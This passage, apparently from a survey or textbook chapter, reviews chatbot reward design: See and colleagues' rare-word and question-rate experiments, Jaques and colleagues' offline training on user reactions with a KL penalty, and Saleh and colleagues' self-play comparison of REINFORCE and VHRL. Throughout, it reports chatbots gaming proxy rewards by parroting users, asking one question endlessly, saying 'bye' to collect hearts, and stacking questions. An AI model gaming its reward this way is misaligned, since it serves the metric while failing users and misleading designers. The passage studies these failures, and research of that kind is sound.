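Weighted decoding may have been too blunt a method, because it acts on each word separately and so makes replies similar by inserting similar words. Training a chatbot on the same cosine similarity might raise it more gracefully, and the later self-play experiments did train on it. But a chatbot can also raise similarity by copying its partner, and See and colleagues' chatbot did this even without such training, so they had to forbid it to reuse any two-word sequence from its partner's messages. The chatbot of Zhang and colleagues also parroted its partner when they trained it on the backward probability. With this ban and no similarity term, See and colleagues' chatbot had slightly better ratings than with ordinary repetition control, including 3.21 against 3.10 for listening.

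### Rare words and interest

Favoring rare words made the chatbot more engaging, up to a point. With a weight of 4 on rarity, its average word rarity (NIDF) matched that of people in PersonaChat, 0.212, and its engagement score was 2.96, compared with 2.82 for the version with only repetition control. With a weight of 8, average rarity nearly doubled, engagement fell to 2.39, and the score for making sense was 2.87, compared with 3.58 without the feature. At a weight of 7, the chatbot told a partner who was studying law, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test." At 10, it produced a string of words from several languages.

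The opposite extreme, a weight of −10, favoured the most common words and was just as unpopular, with an engagement score of 2.41. So the best value of this feature lies somewhere in the middle, and a reward function that always rewarded rarer words would lead away from it.

The main reason for using rarer words was to increase interest, but they hardly changed the interest ratings. The version with a weight of 4 scored 2.94, and the version without the weighting scored 2.84. See and colleagues had expected a larger effect and ran a second test, in which new judges read two of the recorded conversations side by side and chose the more interesting speaker. Each comparison had about 300 usable judgments.

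| Version with rarer words | Interest on the scale (2.84 without) | Share of side-by-side choices won |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding, weight 6 | 2.93 | 84.1% |
| Weighted decoding, weight 4 | 2.94 | 75.5% |
| Conditional training, setting 7 | 2.81 | 56.2% |

All three versions won significantly, even the one that had scored slightly lower on the scale. The last two had almost the same average rarity, 0.212 and 0.216, but one won by a much larger margin. Part of the reason may be how often they asked questions, which is hard to hold constant while changing another feature of the conversation. The version with conditional training asked questions in only 17% of its replies, compared with 46% for the other.

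### Rating scales and side-by-side choices

See and colleagues offered two explanations for why the scale missed a difference that was so large in the side-by-side test. The first was that interest is especially subjective, so one person's "a little interesting" is another's "very interesting", and the average over many people is noisy. The second was that the raters had judged the task and not the chatbot, because small talk between two strangers with invented personalities can only be so interesting, whoever is talking.

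Later data support the first explanation. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports rater agreement for two sets of conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on interestingness was 0.38 in one set and 0.21 in the other, below the averages of 0.44 and 0.33 for all the qualities rated.

The wording of the questions supports the second explanation. The scale asked, "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?", while the side-by-side test asked which speaker was more interesting to talk to. Human partners scored only 2.92 on the scale, so there was little room above 2.84. But the judges in the side-by-side test also compared instead of scoring, answered a different question, and read conversations instead of taking part in them, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

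*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) ran more side-by-side tests on the same recorded conversations. When comparing how interesting the chatbots were, judges chose the one with rarer words over the one with only repetition control 71% of the time, although the two chatbots' unadjusted scores on the scale differed by just 0.04. The wording of the question affected results here too. In a trial with about 20 judges per question and one pair of conversations, 87% agreed when asked which speaker was interesting if one had to be interesting and the other boring, and 70% agreed when asked which speaker was more boring.

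Side-by-side choices are more sensitive than ratings, but they may pick up the wrong differences, such as length. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared a chatbot with and without a minimum reply length. Judges who compared whole conversations chose the wordier version as more interesting 85% of the time, while ratings on a scale implied a win rate of 65%. Smith and colleagues suspected that seeing the two side by side made the difference in length more obvious. The judges often mentioned "information" in their reasons, and "more information" was also the top reason people gave for preferring the chatbot with rarer words.

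Readers may also overlook nonsense that would annoy a participant. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot with one whose replies made less sense in context. Readers who saw the two side by side chose the better one as more interesting 59% of the time, but ratings from people who had chatted with the bots implied 70%. The 84.1% win therefore calls for some caution, because people who had talked to the winning version rated it as making less sense than its rival.

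Comparisons also don't always produce more agreement. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, pairs of raters agreed on 58% of choices between two options and on 75% of yes-or-no judgments. But *IntrEx* (2025) used comparisons to improve agreement among more than 100 language learners who rated how interesting conversations between teachers and students were. A designer who wants to check a proxy for interest probably needs both kinds of test.

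### How many questions to ask

The question rate is the easiest of the four features to measure and the easiest to reward. Here are the ratings for six settings.

| Replies containing a question | Engagement | Listening | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.76 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.79 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.83 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.92 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.66 |
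| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.74 |

Engagement was highest when the chatbot asked questions in 65.7% of its turns, and listening was highest at 48.9%. People in PersonaChat asked questions in 28.8% of their turns, so the raters liked a chatbot that asked questions far more often than people did. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, and another run could easily move either peak, but engagement, listening and interest were all lower at 99.5% than at their best.

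Under the rule from the Lisbon example, a chatbot that asks questions in a fraction $q$ of its replies earns an average reward of

$$r(q) = q$$

This term increases up to $q = 1$, so training would push the chatbot towards asking a question every time, well past the rate people enjoyed most. Giving the term a smaller weight doesn't move its maximum. Other terms in the reward may hold the rate down, but the resulting rate then depends on the weights the designer happened to choose.

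A designer could instead reward closeness to a target:

$$r(q) = -(q - 0.657)^2$$

The reward is highest when 65.7% of replies are questions and falls as the share moves away from that in either direction. In a conversation with six replies, four questions would earn almost the maximum of 0, while six would earn −0.12.

However, the target works only if the program scores the whole conversation. A single reply either has a question or doesn't, so its $q$ is 1 or 0. If the program scores one reply at a time, a question earns −0.12 and a statement −0.43, so the chatbot again does best by always asking. With the listening optimum of 48.9% as the target, a question would earn −0.26 and a statement −0.24, so the chatbot would do best by never asking. Scoring the whole conversation avoids this but brings back the credit assignment problem.

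The designer also has to decide which rating to optimize, because enjoyment and listening peaked at different rates of question-asking. Both rates come from a task that told people to get to know each other, and See and colleagues warned that people may be less patient with constant questions in real social conversations. They also suspected that crowdworkers chatting for money are not very engaging partners, and perhaps not good judges of engaging conversation either.

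Only 11.9% of raters said that the chatbot with the 99.5% question rate asked too much about them, although people enjoyed its conversations less than those at the optimal rate. Its average on that question, before adjustment, was 2.94, where 3 meant "a good amount" and 4 meant too much. A designer relying on those answers would have left the rate near 100%.

A target rate also ignores what the questions are about. Four questions about football would earn the traveller's chatbot the same reward as four about Lisbon. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that, in conversations with current language models, questions that expressed curiosity were associated with more engaged replies from users than comparable questions that did not, though the size of the effect varied between datasets. This was a correlation in existing conversations, but it suggests that counting question marks misses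 something that later rewards, based on the information gained from a question, are designed to measure.

Clarifying questions, even useful ones, can make people like a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with how good its answers are. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a language model for everyday decisions, with or without clarifying questions from the model. The questions made people more satisfied and more likely to feel understood, but people also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

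## Rewarding the user's visible reactions: offline training at MIT

See and colleagues asked people what they thought of a chatbot after the conversation. People also give clues while they chat. Someone enjoying a conversation may type more, laugh or sound pleased. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned such clues into rewards. They wanted a signal that required no effort from users. Their website had buttons for voting a reply up or down, but people rarely pressed them.

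The reward is a weighted sum of seven terms.

| Term | What the program measures | Weight | Depends on the user's reaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How positive the user's response sounds | 0.142 | Yes |
| Change in sentiment | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.142 | Yes |
| Laughter | How often "ha" occurs in the user's response | 0.153 | Yes |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's response | 0.148 | Yes |
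| Conversation length | Number of turns | 0.120 | Yes |
| Similarity | How close the chatbot's reply is to the user's message, as sentence vectors | 0.138 | No |
| Questions | 0.5 for a question word, 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 | No |

To measure sentiment, Jaques and colleagues used a network trained on tweets to predict which of 64 common emojis would go with the user's message. They gave each emoji a positive or negative weight by hand, and the score is the weighted sum of the predictions.

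The laughter term looks the simplest, but a literal search for "ha" would also match "what", "that" and "have". Jaques and colleagues reported that laughter was extremely rare, so their program presumably didn't count such words as laughter.

Oddly, the length term gives most of the credit for a long conversation to the replies just before the user left. In a conversation of $N$ turns, reply number $n$ receives a reward of $\gamma^{N-n}N$, where $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value used in training, the second-to-last reply of a six-turn conversation receives 3 and the first receives 0.19.

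The similarity term compares the chatbot's reply with a message the user has already sent, so the chatbot can raise it by echoing the user, whatever the user does next. Jaques and colleagues nonetheless counted it among the terms that depend on a human reaction. The chatbot can also raise the question term on its own, by asking questions. Together, these two terms make up 30% of the reward's total weight.

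### Learning from a fixed set of conversations

The other five terms have a practical drawback. The 2016 reward could score any reply, including one the chatbot had just made up, but nobody has reacted to a reply that nobody has read. Jaques and colleagues also did not want a chatbot to learn live from the public, because users might teach it to be offensive. So they trained offline, meaning on a fixed set of recorded conversations. (In separate experiments, the same group used self-play.)

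The researchers had put more than 40 chatbots on a public website over several months. The chatbots were recurrent networks of various designs, trained on film dialogue or on casual conversations from the forum Reddit. The recorded conversations contained 14,232 exchanges, each made up of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. This is little data for training a system that chooses each word from a vocabulary of 20,000.

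The training method was Q-learning, which can in principle learn from conversations that other chatbots had. The action here is a single word instead of a whole reply. A network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after adding word $a$ to conversation $s$, and training moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the conversation after the word. If the word ends the reply, $s'$ also includes what the user typed in response.

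The maximum in this formula tends to be an overestimate. It is taken over all 20,000 words, but the recordings usually show what happened after only one of them. The network has to estimate the values of the rest, and some estimates will be far too high. If all the words were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate would be about four standard deviations too high on average. The update then passes this overestimate back to the previous word.

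A chatbot that learned live would try the overvalued word, get little reward and lower its estimate. Offline, the chatbot never tries the word, so nothing corrects the error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error. They used the same method and the same data to train two programs to control a simulated hopping robot. One collected the data through its own trial and error, while the other only received the recordings and did far worse in every trial. A program trained on recordings of an expert also did badly, because it overestimated the value of actions the expert had not taken and soon switched to them.

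Jaques and colleagues tried several remedies. They ran the network five times with different parts randomly switched off and kept the lowest estimate, so that the chatbot would rely less on uncertain values. They also replaced the maximum with a smoother average that is less sensitive to a single badly wrong estimate. A penalty for moving too far from the chatbot they had started with made the most difference.

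### The KL penalty

The starting chatbot had learned to imitate a large amount of ordinary text, so it gave very low probabilities to strings of words that no one would write. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from this starting distribution $p$:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible replies $y$ to a given conversation. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It becomes large when π often produces replies that $p$ considers very unlikely. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

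$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

in which $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

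When this expression replaces $r(y)$ in $J$, the terms in $\log p(y)$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals $\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is proportional to the starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

This proof relies entirely on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, as does Dymetman's version in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. Dymetman traces the idea to control theory in the 2000s and notes that researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it. The same penalty is now common in training language models on human preferences.

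The formula makes it possible to work out when an exploit pays. For two replies $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose $a$ is a nonsensical string that exploits the reward and $b$ is a natural reply. Under the starting model, $a$ is only $10^{-10}$ times as probable as $b$, but its reward is 10 higher. With β = 1, the trained chatbot's ratio of $a$ to $b$ is $10^{-10} \times e^{10}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so it almost never produces the exploit. With β = 0.25, the ratio is $10^{-10} \times e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{7}$, and the chatbot produces almost nothing else. The two replies are equally likely at a β of about 0.43.

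Jaques and colleagues set their equivalent of β to 2, which would make this exploit even rarer than setting it to 1. They applied the penalty by adding $\log p - \log \pi$ to the reward for each word. Training on a limited set of recordings only approximates the ideal policy. The penalty also does little against an exploit that is already fluent and common, as later experiments showed more clearly.

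### What the penalty fixed

Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used the maximum of 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in every reply. When a user wrote "hey, what's up?", it began with "where did you get??" and continued with fragments about how exciting that sounded. Two turns later, it began with the same words again. The question term counted question marks and rewarded a meaningless question as much as a good one, so the constant questions are roughly what one would expect. The long replies are harder to explain, because the reward had no term for the length of the chatbot's own replies. They may have resulted from the overestimated values.

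With the penalty, the chatbot answered the same greeting in recognisable English. It wrote that it wasn't sure but was glad to see the user, and added "i'm so happy that you're not alone". The reply was friendly but hardly answered "what's up?".

Jaques and colleagues paid 90 online workers to talk to the new chatbots for at least three turns each and collected 718 sets of ratings. The workers scored overall quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, but did not rate how interesting the conversation was. The last row of the table below, for the starting model, comes from the appendix of a follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), which reprints most of the 2019 ratings.

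| Chatbot | Quality | Fluency | Relatedness | Total of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 1.91 | 11.91 |
| No penalty, lowest of five estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 11.07 |
| KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.38 | 13.98 |
| KL penalty, smoothed maximum | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.31 | 14.67 |
| KL penalty, smoothed maximum, average of several starting models | 2.60 | 3.47 | 2.49 | 14.44 |
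| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 3.11 | 4.34 | 3.02 | 18.59 |

The penalty raised quality from 1.87 to between 2.33 and 2.60. The penalised chatbots also had higher total ratings than those without the penalty, and the difference was statistically significant. This supports the claim that the penalty improves offline training.

But people preferred the chatbot trained without reinforcement learning. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that training had not improved quality ratings over the starting model. The figures published a year later are worse. The starting model's total has a confidence interval of about 16.8 to 20.4, and the penalised chatbots' intervals all end below 16.8. Judging by the totals, the penalty prevented less than half of the damage from training on this reward.

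Jaques and colleagues thought that the reward left out part of what makes a good conversation, and their data also suggest this. Among each method's ten best conversations, the penalised chatbot with the ordinary maximum drew the most words and the highest reward from users, but users rated it no higher than the other penalised versions.

### One reward at a time

To find out which terms were useful, Jaques and colleagues trained a separate chatbot on each one, always with the KL penalty. They also trained one on the users' up and down votes.

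| Trained only on | Quality | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 2.47 | 2.42 | 3.23 | 15.40 |
| Questions | 2.29 | 2.20 | 2.60 | 14.71 |
| Words elicited | 2.11 | 2.04 | 2.55 | 13.70 |
| Change in sentiment | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.84 | 13.60 |
| Conversation length | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.48 | 13.57 |
| Votes | 2.14 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 13.00 |
| User's laughter | 1.96 | 1.93 | 3.20 | 12.98 |
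| Similarity | 1.93 | 2.11 | 2.52 | 12.43 |

The chatbot trained on the user's sentiment had the highest total, and the one trained on similarity had the lowest. People rated the similarity-trained chatbot's replies as less related to what they had said (2.11) than the sentiment-trained chatbot's (2.42), even though rewarding similarity was supposed to keep the chatbot on topic.

However, the intervals overlap widely. The two relatedness scores have margins of 0.45 and 0.39, both larger than the difference between the scores. Even the intervals for the highest and lowest totals overlap slightly. So the experiment does not show that rewarding similarity makes a chatbot less relevant, though it gives some reason to doubt that it makes one more relevant. See and colleagues had found the same with a different method.

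One explanation for the sentiment result is that pleasing someone usually requires paying some attention to what they said. A person who has just described a bad day will probably not respond happily to a random remark. The similarity reward depends on how closely two sentences resemble each other, whether or not the person thought the reply made sense.

The laughter-trained chatbot became the most supportive and cheerful of the group, and its empathy score was almost as high as the sentiment-trained chatbot's, but it had the lowest relatedness score in the table. Supportive phrases such as "keep your head up" fit many conversations but have little to do with the specific things being discussed.

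The chatbots trained to ask questions and to elicit positive sentiment did so with new users, but the one trained to elicit long responses was not the best at eliciting them. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the small amount of data. A chatbot can ask a question regardless of how the user behaves, but to get strangers to write more, it has to learn what they respond to, and 14,000 exchanges may not be enough for that.

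These measures work better for judging a chatbot than for training one. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied 12 chatbots on the same website, without reinforcement learning. They combined measures of sentiment, laughter, similarity, questions and words typed into one score, with weights from a regression on people's quality ratings. When they computed this score on each chatbot's conversations with itself, it correlated with the chatbots' human quality ratings at above 0.7, far better than earlier automatic measures did, though 12 chatbots is a small sample.

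In the same study, conversations with high ratings had more similarity between the user's messages and the replies, and users tended to leave when the replies were dissimilar. Of the other qualities people rated, relatedness was the most strongly correlated with overall quality. Rewarding similarity was therefore sensible, but these chatbots had not learned to raise their similarity score, so their similar replies were more likely to be relevant than those of a chatbot trained to do so. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned against pushing similarity or sentiment too far in self-play because doing so made the replies less diverse. They also advised anyone who trained on the combined score to compute it on conversations with an outside partner or a fixed copy of the chatbot.

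### The 2020 follow-up

For the follow-up, Jaques and colleagues collected more data and chose the reward terms more systematically. They now had 46,061 exchanges and kept 45,179 after removing profanity, one-character responses and other unusable messages. They wrote 30 candidate measures and kept those that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones.

Neither conversation length nor specificity, the measure of word rarity that See and colleagues had used, was higher for the replies people liked. These were the obvious proxies for engagement and interest. Votes were scarce, so this is weak evidence against them, but the specificity result fits the small effect of rare words on interest ratings in See and colleagues' experiment.

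The new reward had eight terms. The user's sentiment, the user's laughter, the chatbot's sentiment and the chatbot's questions each had a weight of 0.10. The other four, with 0.15 each, were similarity of sentence vectors, overlap of words with the user's message, avoiding repeated words within a reply, and avoiding them across the conversation. What the user did therefore made up 20% of the weight, compared with 70% in 2019. The method still relied on recordings of people, but the chatbot could earn most of the new reward regardless of how the user reacted.

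Eighty workers then gave 600 sets of ratings after conversations of at least six turns. The starting model, a simpler version than the one from 2019, scored 2.65 for quality. The chatbots trained with the KL penalty scored 2.23 and 1.98, and the one without it scored 1.30. The penalised chatbots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the starting model, despite their lower quality scores.

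Jaques and colleagues pointed to repetition. The largest gap was in diversity, where the starting model scored 4.05 and the penalised chatbots 2.65 and 2.30. The researchers suggested that training had narrowed the chatbots to a few kinds of reply that had gone well in the recordings. Avoiding repetition made up 30% of the reward, but those terms counted repeated words, so a chatbot could express the same cheerful sentiment in different words without being penalised.

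When they again trained separate chatbots on single terms, the one trained to avoid repetition had the highest total, 15.48. The one trained on the user's sentiment, the term that had come first in 2019, totaled 14.40, although its quality rating of 2.60 was the highest of the group and about equal to the starting model's. Laughter and votes moved from near the bottom to the middle. Such changes in rank are not surprising with 40 ratings per chatbot and intervals of about two points either way. None of the totals exceeded the starting model's 16.03.

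The chatbot trained on similarity of sentence vectors did badly again, scoring 2.03 for relatedness. The one trained on word overlap, a cruder measure, scored 2.45, and those trained to avoid repetition or ask questions scored 2.63 and 2.65. None of these differences is conclusive, but in both years training on closeness of meaning gave a below-average score for relatedness, the quality it was meant to improve.

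The chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment had the lowest total score, 12.05. It was good at drawing positive reactions from users, but it scored only 1.90 for quality and 1.88 for relatedness.

### Reactions to current chatbots

These chatbots were tiny by current standards, and a modern language model would not ask "where did you say to me?". But user reactions are still hard to interpret, partly because most people do not react visibly to most replies. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two problems with such data. It has no definite negative examples, since someone who doesn't laugh may still have enjoyed the reply, and it suffers from selection bias, since the people who react may not be typical.

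Users can also react positively to the wrong thing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two large collections of conversations with language models and found that praise was rare. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some of the praise came from users encouraging a model to help with something harmful. Training on the content of users' complaints improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

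In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed at Meta that with far more data, a reward based on reactions does change what users do. They trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji and used its prediction as one term of a chatbot's reward, with a KL penalty. In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies that contained "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. "Bye" is an ordinary word, so a KL penalty does little to discourage it. This chatbot also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before and sometimes said goodbye to users who had just greeted it.

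## One reward, two training methods: the self-play experiments

The low ratings of the offline chatbots could have come from the reward, the small fixed set of recordings, or both. In a separate project, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had chatbots practise by talking to copies of themselves, so that the program could score new replies instead of recorded ones. They also used two methods to train chatbots on each reward. A reward for asking questions produced the worst-rated chatbot in their test with one method and the best-rated with the other.

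### Five rewards and a copy to talk to

| Reward | What the program scores in each reply |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | How positive it sounds, according to the emoji network from the offline experiments |
| Question | A bonus if it contains both a question word and a question mark |
| Repetition | A penalty for words from the chatbot's own earlier turns, except question words and very common words |
| Similarity | The cosine between its sentence vector and that of the partner's message |
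| Toxicity | A penalty equal to the probability, according to a classifier, that it is toxic |

The repetition measure is adapted from the one See and colleagues used. None of the five rewards needs a human reaction.

Each practice conversation began with a random sentence from a collection of 109,000 Reddit conversations. The chatbot and its copy then took three turns each, for a total of seven utterances. The copy stayed fixed while the chatbot learned. Saleh and colleagues kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to degenerate and drift off topic.

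### Word-level and utterance-level training

The starting model was a recurrent network trained to imitate the Reddit conversations. It produces a reply in two stages. One part of the network reads the conversation and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, from which the program draws a vector $z$ of 600 numbers. Another part then writes the reply word by word, with $z$ as an input throughout. The vector serves as a rough, partly random plan for the whole reply.

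The first training method was ordinary REINFORCE, applied to the words. The second method, variational hierarchical reinforcement learning (VHRL), also trained the choice of $z$. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\alpha\,R\,\ln p_\theta(z|s) + \beta\,R\,\ln \pi_\theta(a|z,s)\right)$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the sequence of words in the reply, and $R$ is the discounted return from that reply onwards. The constants α and β set the strength of the two parts. The part with β trains the words, as REINFORCE does, and the part with α trains the distribution that $z$ comes from.

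For a single number $z$ with mean μ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} \ln p(z|s) = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the program draws 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, a return of 2 moves the mean to 0.16, closer to the drawn value, and a return of −2 moves it to −0.16. Each step changes the odds of whole replies, whereas word-level training has to find a good reply by choosing one word at a time from 20,000.

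Saleh and colleagues expected VHRL to help with properties that depend on a whole sentence, and it mostly did. VHRL raised the repetition and similarity rewards more than REINFORCE did. The two methods did equally well on sentiment and toxicity, which depend more on individual words. REINFORCE scored higher on the question reward.

Researchers still have to choose the unit of training. Zhang notes that work on mathematical reasoning usually treats each token as an action, while work on language-model agents treats each complete response as one. For emotional-support conversations, *MICA* (2026) gives credit to individual turns. Comparing several replies at every turn would require exponentially more simulated conversations as the dialogue gets longer, so the method combines each reply's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it.

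### Last place and first place for the question reward

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 online workers for two tests, one of single rewards and one of combined rewards. The workers chatted about whatever they liked for at least three turns, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and contingency, or how much its replies depended on what the user had said. They did not rate interest. These are the results for the single rewards.

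| Reward | Method | Quality | Diversity | Contingency | Total | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | VHRL | 3.27 | 4.47 | 2.88 | 14.14 | 11.68 |
| Repetition | VHRL | 3.00 | 4.41 | 2.84 | 13.12 | 10.66 |
| Toxicity | VHRL | 2.76 | 4.34 | 2.64 | 12.82 | 11.32 |
| Sentiment | REINFORCE | 2.80 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 12.43 | 11.02 |
| Sentiment | VHRL | 2.72 | 4.32 | 2.50 | 12.28 | 11.12 |
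| Similarity | REINFORCE | 2.71 | 3.86 | 2.73 | 12.10 | 12.36 |
| Toxicity | REINFORCE | 2.71 | 4.06 | 2.55 | 11.98 | 10.74 |
| Repetition | REINFORCE | 2.74 | 4.28 | 2.30 | 11.92 | 11.52 |
| Similarity | VHRL | 2.51 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 11.14 | 11.56 |
| Question | REINFORCE | 2.39 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 9.80 | 12.98 |

(The totals are the published ones. For some reason they are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sum of the four published ratings, but adding up the ratings leaves the same chatbots first and last.)

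The REINFORCE chatbot quickly learned one question and kept asking it. Each repeat earned the full reward, because the rule checked only for a question word and a question mark. The two question chatbots differed most in diversity. The REINFORCE chatbot scored 2.45 and the other scored 4.47, as expected given the repetition.

The VHRL chatbot's questions were not especially clever, but a person could at least answer them without feeling stuck in a loop. In a conversation that Saleh and colleagues print, the chatbot asks what the user does for fun. The user says they read books, and the chatbot then asks what they like to do in life. Two turns later it asks about music.

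The reward doesn't explain why VHRL avoided the loop, since repeating a single question would have earned the maximum under either method. Perhaps the random vector kept leading to different questions under VHRL, while word-level training taught the network to write the same one whatever the vector was. Saleh and colleagues did not test this. The better chatbot earned less of the reward. A designer can't rely on the training method to prevent an exploit, and VHRL might have ended up in the same loop with more training. The loss had no term to keep the chatbot close to its starting model, like the KL penalty in the offline experiments.

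The results also don't show that rewarding questions improved the chatbot, because this test did not include the starting model. Saleh and colleagues didn't publish margins of error either. The gap between 9.80 and 14.14 is probably too large to be chance, but the order of the chatbots in the middle of the table means little.

Current language models still exploit rewards by asking questions, even when the reward comes from a trained model instead of a written rule. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that models learned to stack several questions in one reply, whether they were trained on scores for single replies or on scores averaged over a simulated conversation. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained with a small language model as judge asked unnecessary clarifying questions and repeated recent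 turns word for word. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge.

### Longer chats with a worse chatbot

Workers could leave after three turns, so Saleh and colleagues used chat length as a sign of engagement. This had some support, since Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found on the same website that people talked longer in conversations they rated highly. But the chatbot with the repeated question had the longest chats of the ten, with an average length of 12.98, and the lowest total rating. The chatbot with the second-highest total had the shortest chats, averaging 10.66.

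Across the ten chatbots, the correlation between chat length and total rating is about −0.56, but it falls to about −0.1 without the chatbot that repeated its question. So longer chats don't reliably indicate either a better or a worse chatbot. It is unclear why people kept talking to the one that repeated itself. Its question invited an answer, and some workers may have continued to see whether it would ever say anything else.

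Saleh and colleagues nonetheless interpreted the long chats with their best combined-reward chatbot as a sign of interest. Their results for the question reward make this interpretation hard to accept without a direct rating of interest.

### More similarity, less relevance

VHRL raised the similarity score more than REINFORCE did, but users rated its replies as less contingent on what they had said (2.22 against 2.73). The 2.22 was the lowest of the ten contingency scores. The highest, 2.88, went to the VHRL chatbot trained on questions.

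Saleh and colleagues chose a newer sentence encoder because it agreed better with human judgments of dialogue, but their result still resembles those of See and colleagues and of the offline experiments. The comparison of the two methods adds that the chatbot that got more of the similarity reward seemed less relevant to users, though without margins of error the difference of 0.51 is suggestive at best.

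In one printed conversation, a user asks such a chatbot about its hobbies, and it says that it likes to play video games "too". The user says they also like them and asks for its favourite, and the chatbot answers, "do you play?" Both replies stay close to the topic, but the first wrongly implies that the user had already mentioned liking video games, and the second asks a question the user has more or less just answered.

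### Combining all five rewards

Saleh and colleagues proposed training on all five rewards at once, on the theory that partly conflicting goals are harder to exploit together. A chatbot that repeats one question would still collect the question reward but would lose points for repetition. (There may be a loophole. The penalty ignores question words and very common words, so a question like "How are you?" could probably recur for free.)

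They first standardised each reward, as *PARADISE* did with its measures, and then added them with these weights:

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{rep}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{question}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{sent}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{sim}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{tox}}$$

Each standardised term has a variance of 1. If the terms vary independently, the variance of their weighted sum is the sum of the squared weights, 0.34. Repetition accounts for 74% of this and questions for 18%, while similarity and toxicity account for less than 1% each. The combined reward therefore mostly rewarded avoiding repetition and asking questions.

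| Chatbot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Total | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| Starting model | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Transformer, imitation only | 2.62 | 4.17 | 3.23 | 2.34 | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| VHRL with the two levels trained separately | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.24 | 12.14 |
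| Offline training | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 | 11.17 | 11.44 |

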